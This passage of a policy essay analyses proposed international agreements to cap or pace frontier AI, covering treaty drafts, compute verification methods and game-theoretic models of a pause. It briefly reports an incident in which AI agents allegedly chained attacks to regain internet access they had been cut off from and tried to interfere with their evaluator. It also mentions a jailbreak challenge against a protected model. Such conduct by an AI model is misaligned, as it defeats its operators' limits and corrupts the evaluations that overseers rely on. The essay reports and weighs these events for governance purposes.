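A company planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country's inspectors could block a run in the other country. The technical body could pause a run if its monitoring revealed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions for systems it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

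Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (around $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a monitored facility. Companies could keep their chips but would need permission to move them. Member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, partly to encourage them to join.

If inspectors suspected a secret site, the country concerned would have to let them in within 24 hours, but only once the council had approved the inspection by consensus. As the draft stands, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The drafters modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, as Scher notes in his paper on research restrictions, gives the inspected country no right to refuse. The United States and China would also each run a verification programme with their own intelligence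 services, which would help to find suspicious sites but might not reveal what the chips inside were doing.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop someone from building superintelligence, and other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The threat of attack might deter a small country. But if the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, it could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would attack.

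A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. The draft acknowledges this difficulty and notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

They also acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand might reasonably weigh them differently.

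The version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* published in conference proceedings in July 2026 still says that governments lack the political will for the treaty. It also says the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could weaken it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as the drafters assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP could now produce a model that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year ago, which is about what DeepSeek-V3 used.

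MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the treaty suggests approaching it in stages. The United States and China could start by tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communications and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps.

### Which checks work today

Governments could start checking declared data centres now, if they accepted intrusive methods. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that a cluster is switched off. Disconnecting the chips is the surest way to prevent a forbidden run, but it also stops all permitted work, so Barnett describes it as a last resort. A more practical system would check what the chips were being used for while they ran.

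Researchers have made some progress on detecting large training runs by measuring electricity use. In a typical run, the chips calculate and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. They use more power while calculating, so the data centre's consumption rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Power use doesn't follow this rhythm when chips are answering users' requests.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Each test used five minutes of readings from a simple power meter, which an outside inspector could install and protect from tampering.

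All those readings came from a simulation. The method also relies on detecting a regular cycle, which some other kinds of computing produce. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would cause about three false alarms a day at every site if inspectors treated each period separately. They would do better to combine many readings before accusing anyone. Even then, the meter would show that a company was training a model but not whether the run had exceeded a cap. It would be most useful at a site whose operator had promised to do no training.

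Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment on real hardware in which a sensor on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also examines the current flowing into the chips, using specially instrumented test equipment. Sensors this close to the chips give a clearer signal, but inspectors would need much more access to install them.

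Inspectors could also check a company's own account of its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later asked, the company would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. This could reveal undeclared computing, but someone would still have to judge whether the declared work was legal.

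| Tool | What it could check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and company records | The location of large data centres and the ownership of most chips | In use |
| Training compute accounts | The size of declared training runs | In use, but developers write them |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and switched off | In use at nuclear sites |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Whether someone is running a secret project | In use in other fields |
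| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Prototype |
| Fingerprints of data traffic | Whether a company has declared all its work | Proposed |
| Tamper-proof controls inside chips | What chips are doing, without inspectors on site | Proposed |
| Proof that nobody has kept a copy of a model | Whether a forbidden model is gone | No known method |

The treaty's drafters cite a 2024 estimate that controls inside chips would need two to five years of development before they could withstand a capable government. More than a year after that estimate, the drafters knew of no significant progress.

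### How long could a pause hold?

Even a pause that inspectors could check might become harder to sustain over time. Gan models a leading country and a follower that both pause their frontier AI development. The follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader kept pausing. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The follower could therefore catch up faster if it cheated later. It would need 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

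In the main example, a country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if it gets away with it, but if the other side finds out in time, both race and it scores 1. Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and that the other country has w months to respond. The cheat then escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), so keeping the agreement pays when

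2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383. A shorter time to respond therefore requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept m above about 0.056. At that rate, w must be at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

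| Assumptions | How long cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much, without the joint safety research | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

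Joint safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, the figure of 31.8 months is also the point where the model stops applying, because beyond it the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose the scores for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values behind them, so these dates are not forecasts. The cost of monitoring also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so threatening to restart would not deter cheating.

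The model's standard for deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, cheating would not benefit a country on average, but it would still have a 68% chance of success. A government that regarded one success by its rival as a disaster would be unlikely to accept those odds.

The draft treaty would let its executive council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. If production only replaced worn-out chips with equally powerful ones, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. But the countries would also give up the extra chips they could have used for permitted AI.

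## What agreements are proposed now, and what is said against them?

Proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI range from a duty to declare large training runs to a ban on superintelligence. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have put them forward, but no government has publicly opened negotiations on any of them. Under the weaker proposals, the United States and China would give up less but would be freer to build something dangerous.

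### Warning without a cap

Under the agreement Daley describes, the United States and China could train models of any size, but they would have to declare every run above a compute threshold in advance and let monitors follow it. An undeclared run would break the agreement even if the model was harmless.

Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access to a site if the two did not match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and how to respond to one. Daley's suggested responses include closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets.

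Neither country would have to give up a system it wanted to build. Each would also be less likely to start an emergency programme because of a rumour about the other.

But a warning doesn't prevent the training run it reveals. If American officials learned that China was about to train a model ten times larger than any before it, their most obvious response would be to train a larger one. Daley accepts that an agreement that only provides warning is weaker than a cap. It would still give the two countries much of the equipment and experience they would need to verify a cap later, since inspectors would be measuring the same training runs.

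Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. He recommends that independent experts test the monitoring tools against cheating methods that both sides have agreed on in advance, and report how uncertain the results are. Opponents could still object, but they would find it harder to raise a new technical objection each time an agreement came close.

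### Limits that depend on tests

A treaty could also require outsiders to examine every model above a compute threshold and let them stop the dangerous ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes auditing the model and the developer's security and management for every training run above the threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, whereas the existing network can only advise.

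Earlier proposals set very different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues collected figures from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, from a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, from Trager and colleagues, and from the campaign group PauseAI. Some of these plans would reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory.

| Proposal | Rules begin at | Only an international laboratory may exceed | Nobody may exceed |
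|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, in two papers | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None listed |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |

One H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so the lowest of these thresholds would cover a good deal of university research. Training DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the international laboratory could have trained V3 under Miotti and Wasil's upper threshold, but the model would have fallen below PauseAI's threshold.

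Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make safety tests reliable and comprehensive. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty would therefore have to specify what happens when test results are unclear.

Luca Righetti assumes that the burden of proof will fall on whoever wants to stop a model. A model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon, so he recommends tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to provide evidence of safety. If the results were inconclusive, development would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under theirs. A convincing trial could also take months, during which the company could be using the model in its own laboratory.

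Scholefield and colleagues would start with the measures that are ready and let the treaty add better ones later. The power to pause would probably come last, because the United States would have to let foreign officials stop an American company. China, which doesn't belong to the present network, would have to accept the same for Chinese companies.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments negotiate when to slow or pause AI development rather than how fast AI should advance. Her warning signs include a rapid rise in AI research done by AI alone, cleverer attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and unusual surges in chip use. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work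 before any model had that ability.

The United States and China would need to agree only on preventing a few catastrophes that neither wants, and could still disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI.

However, some of these signs were arguably present when Wagman wrote. Her article mentions Amodei's concern that AI was speeding up AI research, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Governments that signed such a pact might have to brake on the first day, or argue that the signs were not yet strong enough. Setting a numerical threshold for each sign would leave less to dispute, but a surge in chip use, for example, could mean only that a company had found more customers.

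Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and the consequences serious enough that each government does better by complying. She does not expect perfect verification. Her former field, anti-money laundering, offers a modest precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. This pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them, which is not true of the United States or China.

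### Pacing the Frontier

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 made loss of control a much less theoretical worry. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, the company's agents used a chain of attacks to regain internet access after OpenAI had cut them off. The campaign counts more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

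On 28 July, soon after the attack became public, employees of the leading AI companies issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as preparation in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

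The signatories argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all down together.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories the next day. They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one count on the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Employees who did not sign may still have agreed with the statement.

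Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too mild. The signatories wrote that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed", and Soares objected that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, they would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the cautious wording allowed people to sign despite very different views of the danger. He is probably right, but the wording also means that the signatories have not agreed on what would justify a slowdown.

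In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. But Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, noted that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. The companies may therefore need a government's permission even for an agreement that no government has to enforce.

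### OpenAI's moving limit

In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as The Decoder reported. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limits to which such a slowdown might be tied. These would restrict how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and could rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

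Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing the limits.

To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended eight days earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over a text of N tokens, its average error, or loss, is

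log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that models will gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

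Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method, in which a monitor checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Developers can get around a cap on training compute by using better algorithms. A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage here, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers perplexity and so brings the model closer to the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

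However, the figure depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models have the same total loss of 91 on a passage. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 182, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. The second model then looks much closer to a limit, although it predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Developers could solve this by testing their models on the same texts and dividing the loss by the number of characters.

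Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but raised problems that are harder to solve. He noted that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

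Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as good. If governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaving models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A badly designed limit could thus make AI development more dangerous without slowing it much.

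Kaplan's answer is to also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would make an agreement harder to cheat but also harder to verify, because inspectors would have to test finished models for abilities the models might conceal.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to OpenAI's post as written. But a fixed perplexity level combined with a monitoring milestone would be a real conditional limit, if someone other than the developers judged whether they had reached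 the milestone.

### A verified slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 report by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, advocates a slowdown that countries would verify, rather than only preparing for one. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo became more hopeful about such a slowdown after "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo calls his probabilities guesses, and some of his co-authors have different ones.

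Supporters can argue that extra time is more useful now than before. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz thinks a one-year pause at GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have changed nothing, because researchers had no dangerous systems to study and no AI to help them. The commenter thinks six more months might be decisive now, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers much faster.

By that reasoning, the ideal time to slow down is just before AI becomes too dangerous, when it can help most with safety research. A country would also gain most by cheating then. Gan's model also suggests that a long slowdown would need limits on the supply of chips, which would make the slowdown more expensive and require more governments to take part.

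### Red lines and bans

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments but gave examples. One was a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which would restrict use. Another was a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission, which would come closer to a capability limit.

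With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on any such list. The closest they have come is the American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, which predates the call by ten months. Trump and Xi's planned meeting in Miami in mid-December is the last obvious opportunity, but neither has suggested using it to agree on a list. Supporters can still argue that narrow bans are the easiest to agree on, as the protocol on blinding lasers suggests, but they would have to choose lines that matter more to the great powers than blinding lasers did.

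The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much broader. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI.

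Such a ban would address the worst danger directly and leave companies free to build anything less capable. But tests could reveal a violation only after somebody had built the system, so a treaty would have to restrict an earlier step, as MIRI's draft does by capping training compute. Those caps would also prohibit many systems that are not superintelligent.

In September 2026 a civil society statement addressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. A limit here would be attractive because this might be when progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Kaplan also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", though that wording could still allow a great deal of it with oversight.

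Using AI to improve AI has no obvious starting point. An engineer who lets an AI system write code for the next model is already doing this, and few people want to ban that. In June, OpenAI expected AI to determine the pace of AI research within a few years, so a strict ban would stop something the company was working towards. A ban could set its threshold using Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research, but only a company's own staff could easily calculate that measure.

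Anthropic has adopted a much milder rule. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it trained four generations a year, the waits would total at most eight weeks. They would give testers some time to find problems, but a rival that did not wait would gain the same eight weeks.

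### The case against a cap

Any cap would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A cap at the capability level of a year earlier might well have prevented the proof. OpenAI argues that AI is also helping to find treatments for diseases and defend computer networks. It says companies must keep building smarter systems, even if they eventually accept limits.

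How much this should count depends on the size of the danger. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that unrestricted AI would save half of them, and that a cap would delay this by one year, at a cost of 30 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than

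30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

Lost benefits alone are therefore unlikely to change the mind of someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. The more important question is whether a cap would reduce that risk at all.

Opponents of a cap reasonably object that if one country slowed down while another secretly continued, the most capable systems would belong to the country that had broken the agreement, and perhaps to its least careful developer. Supporters reply that a race without a cap also rewards the least careful developer, and offers no chance of catching that developer.

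A cap could also concentrate power. Today's leading companies could stay in front because nobody would be allowed to build something better. Wagman thinks it fair to ask whether the companies calling for a slowdown are also serving their own interests. OpenAI, which now proposes limits, itself argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". An authoritarian government would also be tempted to misuse an inspectorate with access to every large data centre, and Finke warns that a single global AI project could become powerful compared with any one of its members.

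The usual reply is that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since whoever controlled it might not need anyone else's cooperation. This is a good argument against an unrestricted race, but it does not show that the people enforcing a cap could be trusted. It therefore supports a treaty that limits what inspectors may see and do, such as Daley's warning system, more than one that gives a new agency broad powers.

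For now, the US administration's objection matters most, because no cap can work without the United States. Trump argues that regulation could hamper innovation, but his administration does not reject all controls, and it had two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June. It objects mainly to binding US companies to rules that it doubts China would obey.

Some American politicians disagree with it. New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, wants America to lead in AI but cites the July incidents as evidence that the country needs "clear, mandatory rules of the road". His position is compatible with an international slowdown, but one representative's support is far from enough to produce a treaty.

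### When should a limit end?

Most supporters of a cap want it to be temporary, so governments would need to know what conditions would allow them to lift it. Finke considers a case in which NATO's members and China have signed an agreement to cap training compute. Raising the cap would relax the agreement, and raising it far enough would end it. He compares possible conditions for raising the cap by how well they track the real danger, how easily governments could tell that the conditions had been met, and how much freedom they leave each country.

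| Condition for relaxing or leaving the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |
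| A new body sets conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

A fixed end date for a limit is simple, but developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the waiting period preparing to race. A long period without accidents would be weak evidence that the limit could safely end, because it would show only that AI was safe while the limit was in force. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also deliberately cause an incident.

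Governments would have trouble measuring progress on safety, which is the most important condition for lifting a limit. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the earlier result as its exit condition, governments would have lifted the limit too soon.

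A council of experts could weigh many such results, but governments might disagree with its assessment of the risk and resent being bound by it. The council would also have to decide which risks to count, since one country might worry most about rogue AI and another about unemployment.

Finke therefore recommends a two-stage agreement, partly modelled on the ozone treaties, which began without specific limits. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limit at once and postpone only the decision about how to relax it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would then have to accept them.

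If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. This would keep countries from being trapped in a treaty they no longer wanted, but it would let a government that wanted to resume the race reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limit to end. The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite default, because its ban would continue until scientists and the public were satisfied. A government that benefited from the ban could keep it in force by encouraging doubts about safety. Finke suggests that, if unanimity seemed too unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, but any group that mattered would have to include the United States and China.
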